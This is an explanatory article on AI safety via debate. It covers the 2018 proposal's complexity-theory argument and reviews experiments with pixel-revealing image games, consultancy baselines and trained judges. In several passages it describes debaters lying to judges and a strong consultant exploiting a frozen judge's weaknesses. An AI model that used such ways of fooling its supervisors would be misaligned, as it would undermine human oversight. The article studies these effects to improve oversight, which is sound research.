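# Experiments on AI Safety via Debate: What They Found and What They Test

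## The 2018 proposal and its argument from complexity theory

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They supported it with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory they take to solve, and with one small experiment on images. Other researchers have since tried debate with human debaters, with language models and in training runs. How relevant those experiments are to the original argument depends on what the argument assumes.

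### Work that people cannot check

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This only works if people can recognise a good output. If they cannot tell true from false, the process trains models merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues noted in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

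Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person can judge other tasks without being able to perform them. For example, hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot did one. In the hardest cases, the person cannot judge the result either, because the behaviour is too complicated or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong in a way the person misses, and so may the reply to that criticism, and so on.

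Mathematics now provides real examples. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, wrote that most, and perhaps all, of a batch of AI-written papers were hard to read even for experts, and expected that people would need time to understand them. Software can at least check a proof, but it usually can't check a research plan or a policy recommendation.

The problem of how a weaker supervisor can correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system is usually called scalable oversight. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's safety strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect the problem to get harder as the gap in capability widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI in the oversight rather than rely on people alone.

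### The debate game

Debate is one way of putting AI to work in the oversight. In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

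The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for example to favour whichever agent said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues use the running example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no arguments left that it expects to change the judge's mind. Neither debater has listed everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the month or the existence of Hawaii. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

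A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. All the possible arguments about a question, together with the replies to them and the replies to those replies, form a tree. The full case is the whole tree, which is too big to show anyone. A debate follows one path through it. If both agents choose the strongest move at each turn, the end of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. A novice who can't evaluate the moves can still count the score at the end of the game.

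All of this rests on the authors' central claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting an opponent's lie. They regarded this as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings. If the claim is true, they hoped that three other things would be true as well. First, at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Second, ordinary training methods could get close to such an equilibrium. Third, the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures, which matters because developers are less likely to use a method that greatly reduces performance.

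### Debate as a way to train

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, not as a procedure to run each time a user asks a question. Through self-play, two copies of a model debate many questions, a judge decides each debate, and the verdicts serve as the reward. Because human judges are slow and expensive, the authors also suggested training another model to predict the verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates.

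The debating can stop once training is over. If training has gone well, the model has learned that false answers lose, so it should give a true answer at step 2 without a debate. In a later version, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debate still runs when the model is in use, but without human judges. The user trusts the first agent's output unless the second agent points out a flaw.

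Most studies report judge accuracy, meaning how often the judge's verdict is right. In the proposal, however, training is supposed to make the model's own answers true. Suppose a judge decides 80% of debates correctly. A model trained over thousands of rounds to win that judge's verdict might learn to avoid false answers, or it might learn which false answers the judge accepts. Judge accuracy measured before training cannot show which would happen.

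The proposal also differs from "multi-agent debate", the technique described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In that technique, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree, with no judge or winner.

### From P to PSPACE

To prove a theorem about the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes in a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n (n² or n³, for example, but not 2ⁿ). Complexity theorists treat this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. The proposal gives the agents unlimited computing power, so that supervision is the only scarce resource.

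With no agents involved, H answers the question q by itself, and the problems it can solve make up the class P. If one agent gives H a piece of evidence x to check, the class becomes NP, the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to verify. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post with a primer on the subject, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Checking a given list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Whether P and NP are different was still an open question in December 2026.

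The next step adds an opponent. Alice picks x to try to make H output 1, then Bob, who has seen x, picks y to try to make it output 0. Alice can win if there is some x such that H outputs 1 for every y Bob could pick. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∃ stands for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". Problems of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each level adds one more alternation of "there is" and "for every". The holiday question has the same form if the judge can compare any two destinations: is there a place that no other place beats?

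If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the resulting class is PSPACE. It contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues set the rungs beside familiar kinds of machine learning:

| Turns | Formula | Complexity class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
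| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning with one agent |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, the second level of the hierarchy | two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP, the nth level | n-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

Theorem 1 concerns the bottom row. For any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H for which a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer to every instance of L, provided that each side plays optimally against the other and that judge.

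The proof starts from a standard textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form of the table's last row. For each problem, there are a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of turns n such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) is true. This formula describes a game in which "there is an x₀" is Alice's opening move, "for every x₁" covers every reply Bob could make, and so on to the last turn. The formula is true exactly when Alice can force H to output 1 no matter what Bob does. So under optimal play, Alice wins when the answer is "yes" and Bob wins when it is "no".

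The theorem lets a mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, but human judges can only be selected, instructed and trained within the limits of human nature. Irving and colleagues took the result to suggest that, above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the agents' capacity. They left open whether people are above that threshold. The theorem also assumes optimal play without providing a way to reach it. The authors described the complexity results as analogies only, and did not expect practical learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE.

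Later theory has made the mathematics more realistic. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of computing steps. They designed games in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge need only read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. In its method, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the computation is a circuit of s simple logic gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the gate Bob means and three more to check it. For a circuit of about a million gates,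 that comes to 23 bits.

The mathematical argument holds up well and has become stronger over time. It is doubtful whether it still applies when a person replaces H and trained models replace optimal players.

### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers. Their example, worked through with small numbers, shows nearly everything that an experiment would have to reproduce.

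There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add, and can test a single number for primality, but has no time to test every number from 0 to 15. So the rules require Alice to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, or the judge will catch her. Since the true counts are four and two, at least one of hers must be false. Bob, who knows the true counts, picks a half with a false count, and Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

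| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, a claim about how many primes there are below 16 has turned into the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming five primes below 8, but Bob would have picked that half instead, and the game would have ended on a number like 4 or 6.

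If Alice had said six, the true count, her later counts would also have been true whichever halves Bob picked, and the last one would have passed the judge's check. Alice's best opening is therefore the true count, even though the judge never computes it.

The game saves no work with sixteen numbers, but it does with much larger sets, because each halving removes one binary digit. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits. A dispute about how many of them are prime would take 100 rounds, with one addition to check in each round and one primality test at the end.

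The example is easy for debate because Bob, given enough computing power, can always tell which half contains the false count. He cannot do this with an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the faulty one. Irving and colleagues themselves identified another limit. The same halving procedure can settle a dispute about a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that he says is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. But if the simulation involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random noise so that each step looks plausible while the outcome is wildly improbable. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

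### What a test of the argument would need

Together, the theorem, the prime game and the training proposal imply six conditions that an experiment must meet to test this argument rather than a related idea. Irving and colleagues did not list them in this form, but each has a basis in what they wrote.

1. The debaters play close to optimally. A Bob who picks the wrong half lets a false count through, and the result then reflects Bob's weakness and not the merits of the game. The authors accepted that no practical system will play perfectly. They hoped that agents near the optimum would still be trying to be honest, and conceded that this hope was "far from a solid argument". They also described how training could go round in circles: both agents become honest, they forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Buhl, Pfau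 and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list an approximate equilibrium first among the four claims that a developer relying on debate would have to defend. One obstacle that they add is a model that avoids trying certain winning strategies, so that training never reinforces them.

2. The judge is limited, but reliable on the last small claim. In the prime game the judge cannot count the primes below 16 and yet never errs about 15. The 2018 theory models all judges in this way, as "limited but free of error". Real people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Even an unbiased person may have to rule on things they do not understand. The authors imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The debate ends with a one-line inference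 about "functors" and "adjoints", and the judge has to decide whether the line follows without knowing what the words mean. They expected readers to find this uneasy, which seems fair. When an experiment uses a judge who often gets the final claim wrong, a bad result may say more about the judge than about debate.

3. The gap between debaters and judge is one of computation, not of information. Nothing is hidden from the judge in the prime game. The question is fully in view, and with enough time the judge could answer it alone.

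4. The dispute narrows to one claim that the judge can check. This is where the saving comes from. It requires a rule that people may find unnatural: refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however many other points the opponent has made. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a speaker who leaves some of the other side's arguments unanswered pays a penalty. A free exchange in which both sides pile up considerations and the judge goes by the overall impression is a different game. Narrowing may also be impossible for some questions. Irving and colleagues thought that it works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, and were unsure about cases in which many weak pieces of evidence jointly make a strong one.

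5. The debaters are free to choose their answers. Strictly, the proof of Theorem 1 does not need this, since there Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The training proposal does need it, because the answer that an agent picks at step 2 is the product that users will eventually receive. In the intended game no one is forced to lie. Both agents may give the same answer, and an agent may also say that the question is too hard, as long as it can defend that claim against an opponent who disagrees.

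6. The experiment measures whether honesty wins. Judge accuracy can go up for reasons that have little to do with the contest, for example because reading any discussion makes the judge think for longer. The central claim is about incentives. The evidence that bears on it is whether an agent improves its chance of winning by giving the true answer, against the strongest liar available, and, after training, whether its answers have become more accurate.

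Meeting all six conditions at once is hard, and some of the difficulty is inherent. Debaters must be better than people at the task to have a computation gap over a human judge, but the experimenter must still know the right answer to score the result. In 2018 it was close to impossible to find such debaters, because existing systems were mostly weaker than people and could not hold an open-ended conversation, let alone a debate. That obstacle is much smaller now that AI systems write proofs that experts struggle to read.

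### The experiments that the 2018 paper proposed

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their own experiments did not meet these conditions. They used debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. The debaters see something that the judge cannot, and the rules limit how much of it they can pass on. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the same substitution of greater knowledge for greater capability.

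The simplest design in the 2018 proposal used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two agents see the full image and each declares a digit. They then take turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, to a judge that sees only those pixels. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. An agent cannot lie about a pixel, but it can choose pixels that mislead. This was the only design the researchers tested formally, and with six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

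In a second design, meant for people, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from a human judge. The players may say anything they like and draw rectangles on a blank frame, but each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel, so not revealing it amounts to admitting that she is right. When Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob has to invent another explanation, perhaps that the green is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice can then ask why there is no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The players eventually narrow their disagreement to one spot, and revealing a pixel settles it. Of the paper's designs, this one comes closest to the narrowing in the prime game. The paper also suggests a version in which the judge cannot see a Wikipedia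 page and each player can reveal one word of it.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives less definite plans for questions on which judges are biased. One is to find a field in which people answering alone tend to be prejudiced, and see whether the bias grows or shrinks as debates go from one step to two or three.

In the digit and photograph games, one player has to lie. Irving and colleagues gave two reasons for this rule. The first is that human players might otherwise tell the truth out of habit, and nobody would learn how well lying works. The second is that if the honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, so an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. This inference is valid, but it depends on the honest player beating every liar, and a win over one mediocre liar supports much less. Requiring a player to lie also departs from the intended game, which Irving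 and colleagues had recommended partly because no player in it has the job of fooling the judge.

It matters more that the picture is hidden from the judge. This creates an information gap, in which the debaters can see something the judge cannot, such as an image or a story. In a capability gap, judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. Showing the judge the hidden material would close an information gap, but the prime game has no hidden material to show. When there is an information gap, the debaters contribute evidence, and since pixels and verified quotations cannot be false, much of the contest depends on who selects the more telling pieces. Such a debate can succeed even if neither debater reasons better than the judge.

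The 2018 proposal covers questions about things too big to show to a person, such as a ten-gigapixel image of the sky or the whole internet, and lets agents reveal small true parts of them. A judge with ten minutes and a million pages is in practice not much better off than one who can't look at the pages at all. Withholding the pages from the judge is therefore a reasonable model of one thing that will make advanced AI hard to supervise, but a poor model of the other difficulties, including longer chains of reasoning and greater skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made much the same criticism in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, calling the limit on the judge artificial and arguing that the gap in experiments should ideally also come from differences in various capabilities.

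Most later studies nevertheless build on this experimental part of the paper and not on the theorem. Michael and colleagues hid a long story from the judge, had one human debater defend the right answer and another defend a wrong one, and let both quote short passages. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) put language models in the same roles, and it turned to hidden texts after finding no benefit from a capability gap alone. In a 2025 review of the field, Buhl and colleagues concluded that debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had more information than the judge, but that this had not carried over to experiments with little or no such advantage. Studies from 2026 have moved somewhat closer to the original argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking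 in RLAIF* (2026) reports on models trained by debate, but its judge has similar architecture and training data to the model it supervises. The same may not be true of a person supervising a superhuman system.

### Protocols and baselines

Judge accuracy means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from the stronger agents. If there is an information gap, experimenters can test direct answering with and without the hidden text. Without the text, the judge may be close to guessing, so that baseline is easy to beat. With it, the judge has all the information the debaters have, so it would be impressive for debate to match that score. If there is only a capability gap, the two versions are the same, and debate has to improve on what the judge can do alone with the full question in view.

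The other usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single agent, the consultant, argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears from no opponent. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word limit so that the judge would read as much argument per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who sounds the same whether or not the answer is true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI, where the person overseeing a system is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

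Consultancy is probably too easy a baseline to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own results, since having the consultant argue for a wrong answer half of the time lowers the score by design. They considered a clear win over direct answering much stronger evidence for debate.

Some experiments let a participant choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses. In open debate, as Kenton and colleagues ran it, one debater chooses and the other has to take the opposite side. This only partly matches the 2018 game, in which both debaters choose and may agree. The proposer–critic format is a little closer to that game, because the proposer gives its own answer and the critic comments on it and, in some versions, may endorse it. This format also lets researchers measure proposer accuracy, meaning how often the proposer's answer is right whatever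 the judge decides, separately from judge accuracy.

The choice between assigned and open roles can change a result completely. A judge who believes whatever the consultant argues will be right 50% of the time if a coin flip decides the consultant's side. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time, the same judge will also be right 90% of the time, without catching any of the consultant's mistakes. Training the consultant on those verdicts would reward every mistake.

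## Image games with near-perfect debaters

Theorem 1 assumes that both debaters play optimally. Experimenters can come close to this with image games in which each move reveals a small part of a picture, because a computer can search through possible moves and replies until it finds a nearly perfect strategy. Nobody can do this for a debate in English. Image games therefore test how debate behaves near optimal play, but not whether people can follow an argument or detect a convincing lie.

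### The 2018 digit game

Irving and colleagues first trained a small neural network, the judge, to name MNIST digits from six randomly chosen nonblack pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, which saw only four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%. The researchers then froze both judges so that the debates could not change them.

In each game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The players could reveal only non-black pixels. At the end, the judge scored all ten digits, and the player whose digit scored higher won, regardless of the other eight scores. In an example from Irving and colleagues' blog post, the liar wants to pass off a 5 as a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6. The honest player replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

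The players chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search instead of using trained models. This method, used in Go programs, tries many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Each move took 10,000 of these trials, called rollouts, and each rollout ended by running the judge on the resulting pixels. The players therefore had full access to the judge they were trying to convince, on the same images used for the test.

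The liar also had nine chances to win each image, because the researchers played a separate game for each false digit and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies won. The search is partly random, so having nine chances rewards luck as well as skill, and the researchers therefore averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate with six pixels was 87.7% instead of 88.9%.

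"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a version of the game in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge gave any wrong answer.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |
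| 4 | 48.2% | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Commitment accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and about two thirds of it with four. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then switch to whichever wrong digit fits them. The honest player therefore has to use two or three pixels to make all nine wrong digits score lower than the correct one. Against a committed liar, those pixels have to rule out only one digit, which the honest player knows from the start. According to Irving and colleagues, short debates are powerful in theory because declaring an argument in advance reduces what the debate has to cover. The rule that Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii has the same effect.

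The headline figures also slightly overstate debate's benefit, because the judge of a committed debate compares only two digits, while a judge working alone chooses among ten. The liar's nine attempts partly offset this advantage. In the uncommitted game, the judge has the same task as in the baseline, so the rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is probably the fairer measure of how much strategic pixel choice helped.

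Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because the rules did not let players reveal black pixels, so an honest player could not refute an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would have a white line.

### Why pixels alone are a poor language

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) worked out what optimal players would do in a general version of the pixel game. The world is a long list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing the features' true values. The judge updates its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, but it mistakenly treats each revealed feature as if it had been chosen at random rather than by a debater. The MNIST judge makes the same mistake because it was trained on randomly chosen pixels.

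In this model, the honest debater wins if they can reveal every feature the answer depends on. With even one feature too many, debate can fail completely. Suppose the question is whether a hundred switches are all on, and they are. The honest debater has to show all hundred, while the liar only has to talk about other things until the turns run out. In another of the paper's examples, the liar reveals a fact that seems to refute the true answer, and the honest debater must spend a turn revealing a second fact to explain it away. A liar with enough such facts can stall until the end.

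Kovařík and Carey showed that if reversing the order of play has a large effect on a debate game's outcome, the game is probably far from tracking the truth. The MNIST game without commitment does badly on this test. With four pixels, the honest player's win rate is 17 points higher when the liar moves first. Commitment reduces that gap to 3 points.

They thought the most promising remedy was to let debaters make high-level claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear". Such a claim covers many pixels at once and commits the speaker to things the opponent can later show to be false. In the digit game, each player makes exactly one such claim, the digit itself, and it already makes a large difference.

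In the cat-or-dog game that OpenAI built for people, the players can say anything they like about the hidden photograph. Irving and colleagues played it informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" as long as the players knew the game. The honest player usually won, but the researchers did not report win rates and left a formal experiment for later.

In the informal games described in the blog post, Irving and colleagues usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. Inventing a detailed lie on the spot is hard, and the limit was meant to make the game fair to the liar. Honesty tended to win even with this limit. But part of its advantage seems to have come from the slowness of human liars, and a language model may be able to produce consistent detail much faster than a person can. We can't tell from these games how large that part was.

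### Adding an opponent-free comparison

The 2018 digit-game experiment compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels. A single agent choosing informative pixels might have done just as well, so the experiment did not show whether the opponent contributed anything. An August 2026 rerun added a single-agent comparison, much stronger search, and judges that learn.

The experimenters divided each image into 36 square cells, of which the judge sees four. They used three collections of images, each with ten classes: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a "whitened" version of each, for six variants in all. In a whitened collection, all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. This removes the easy cues, so a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values does no better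 than chance.

In the consultancy condition, one agent names a class and reveals four cells to support it. This is open consultancy, but the agent picks the combination of class and cells that will get the highest score from the judge, whether or not the class is correct. In debate, a proposer names a class and a critic tries to lower the judge's score for it. Each chooses two of the four cells. In the two-turn version, the proposer picks both of its cells before the critic picks any. In the four-turn version, they alternate.

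There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, few enough for a computer to examine all of them. With a frozen judge, the agents could therefore play exact minimax, in which each agent makes the best possible move assuming the other will too. The agents played this way in the rerun on all 10,000 test images of each variant, whereas the 2018 search only approximated exact minimax.

For each image, the experimenters picked the four cells that made the judge most confident in the class that a full-image classifier had named. With these cells, the judge came within 2.3 percentage points of that classifier's accuracy on every variant. On MNIST, its accuracy rose from 60.6% with random cells to 99.2%. Four well-chosen cells therefore contain plenty of information, so a good protocol had a lot of room to improve on random ones.

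### Agents of adjustable strength

To test how the results change as the agents try harder to win, the experimenters also used quantilizers, a type of agent that Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer starts from a trusted way of choosing options, such as what a person would be likely to do, ranks the options by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, whereas a maximiser takes the option with the highest score.

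The random pick protects against errors in the scoring. If a few strange options have high scores by mistake, a maximiser will find them, but a quantilizer will usually pick something else. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives Taylor's bound: choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times. The protection is only as good as the trusted distribution. MIRI also noted that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

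In the rerun, the options were cells or sets of cells, and the trusted distribution was a uniformly random choice. An agent at full strength therefore picks the best cells, while an agent at zero strength picks cells at random. Strength affects only the choice of cells. The agent always names the class that it expects to score best, given how the cells will be chosen, so a consultant at zero strength names the class with the highest average score from the weak judge over all 58,905 possible sets of cells.

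### Results with a frozen judge

Proposer accuracy, which here includes the consultant's answers, is the most important figure for a training method. The table shows it for full-strength agents, next to the average over random cells.

| Images | Average over all random cells | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Four-turn debate | Classifier that sees the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
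| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultancy got worse as the consultant got stronger. From zero to full strength, it lost between 3.1 points (MNIST) and 22.8 points (whitened MNIST), depending on the dataset. The judge had learned from random cells, and a strong consultant finds the unusual combinations, among 58,905, that make a shirt look very much like a coat. This is a very simple form of judge hacking, and the consultant did it without being trained to.

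Debate's scores stayed roughly level. At full strength, debate scored 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than consultancy on all six variants, but it was hardly better than the average over random cells, and on three variants it was worse. Even at its best-performing strength, debate beat that average by at most 2.87 points, and by less than one point on four of the six.

The experimenters concluded that the critic acted mainly as a regulariser, which keeps an optimiser away from extreme solutions. A consultant can fool the judge with a particular combination of cells only if it controls all four. When a critic picks two of them, this usually fails, so the proposer does best by naming a class that holds up under many different views of the image, which is usually the true class. On this account, debate protects the judge from exploitation but does not let it supervise anything it could not have supervised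 by averaging.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues compared debate with a single random set of pixels. In the rerun, a single random set of four cells gave 60.6% on MNIST, while the average over all sets gave 93.5% with no strategy involved. The two games differ in their details, so the numbers do not carry over exactly, but a thirty-point gain over one random set is weaker evidence for debate than it seemed in 2018.

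The frozen judge saw the cells but not the proposer's answer, and its accuracy differed from the proposer's. On whitened MNIST, the proposer in a four-turn debate named the right digit 93.3% of the time, while the judge's own best guess was right only 75.8% of the time. Strengthening the critic made the proposer slightly more accurate on nearly every variant, but it made the judge less accurate because half of the evidence came from an agent trying to confuse it. Judge accuracy alone would therefore have made a better critic look harmful.

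### Results with a trained judge

If debate helps only by making up for the judge's errors, the benefit should disappear once the judge has no errors left to exploit. To test this, the experimenters trained the judge during the games. At each step, the agents played against the current judge, which then learned from the true class of the image.

Irving and colleagues had rejected this design in 2018. They argued that training the judge alongside the agents would be a particularly bad test, because it requires someone to know the true answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers who ran the new experiment accepted that their design is not a realistic way to use debate, but they wanted it as a diagnostic test. The judge in the theory has limited computing power but no biases, and a judge trained on deliberately selected evidence is closer to that than one trained only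 on random evidence. Both positions seem reasonable, because a frozen judge is more realistic, while a trained judge is better for finding out why debate works.

Exact search was too slow because the judge kept changing, so each protocol instead used 1,296 trial evaluations by the judge per image. The experiments also tried three rules, under which the critic named no class, named one right after the proposer (possibly the same one), or named one only after all four cells were visible. The next table shows proposer accuracy when the judge could see the named classes as well as the cells.

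| Protocol | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Two-turn debate, critic names no class | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Two-turn debate, critic names a class early | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| Two-turn debate, critic names a class last | 94.1% | 75.5% |
| Four-turn debate, range over the three rules | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared in these runs, with no form of debate ahead by more than 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, in a separate run with a smaller search, two-turn debate led by about one point, which the experimenters estimated was not statistically significant. The judges had mostly learned to accept the proposer's answer while penalising the lies they could catch. They made little use of the contest itself, since judges that received the same cells in shuffled order, without knowing which player had picked each one, did about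 as well.

Two of the designs failed. In one, the critic could name a class early and the judge saw only the cells. Both agents often named the same digit, so neither had any reason to reveal useful evidence, and judge accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, roughly what random cells give. The same could happen under the 2018 proposal, which allows both debaters to give the same answer. Having the critic name its class last avoids the problem. In the other design, the judge learned to predict whether the proposer's claim was correct instead of which class the image belonged to. Proposer accuracy fell to about 10% for ten of the thirteen judges, even as the judges' training error kept falling. This is probably because a judge can do well at that task by expecting every claim to be false, so the proposer gains nothing by telling the truth.

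### How far the regulariser explanation goes

The evidence that a critic limits exploitation of a frozen judge is strong, because play was exact and the effect appeared on all six variants and was largest where consultancy had performed worst. It is harder to establish from these games that the critic does not supply the advantage described by the theorem, and the experimenters did not rule out that debate could do better elsewhere.

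Their main caveat is that random cells from a picture of a digit are informative, so averaging over them already works well. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about the plot, and an average over many such readings might still favour the wrong answer. Debate could beat averaging by a wide margin there, and its narrow margin here is largely specific to small pictures.

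The comparison with consultancy under a trained judge does not depend on that average, but it has another weakness. The experimenters advise first checking whether the consultant's best strategy is dishonest, because an opponent can add little if that strategy is already honest. On MNIST, the trained consultant was right 94% of the time, which left debate little room to improve. Whitened Fashion-MNIST is a better test because a classifier with the full image gets 97%, while both protocols reached only around 76%. Debate did almost no better than consultancy despite that room to improve, which counts in favour of the experimenters' reading.

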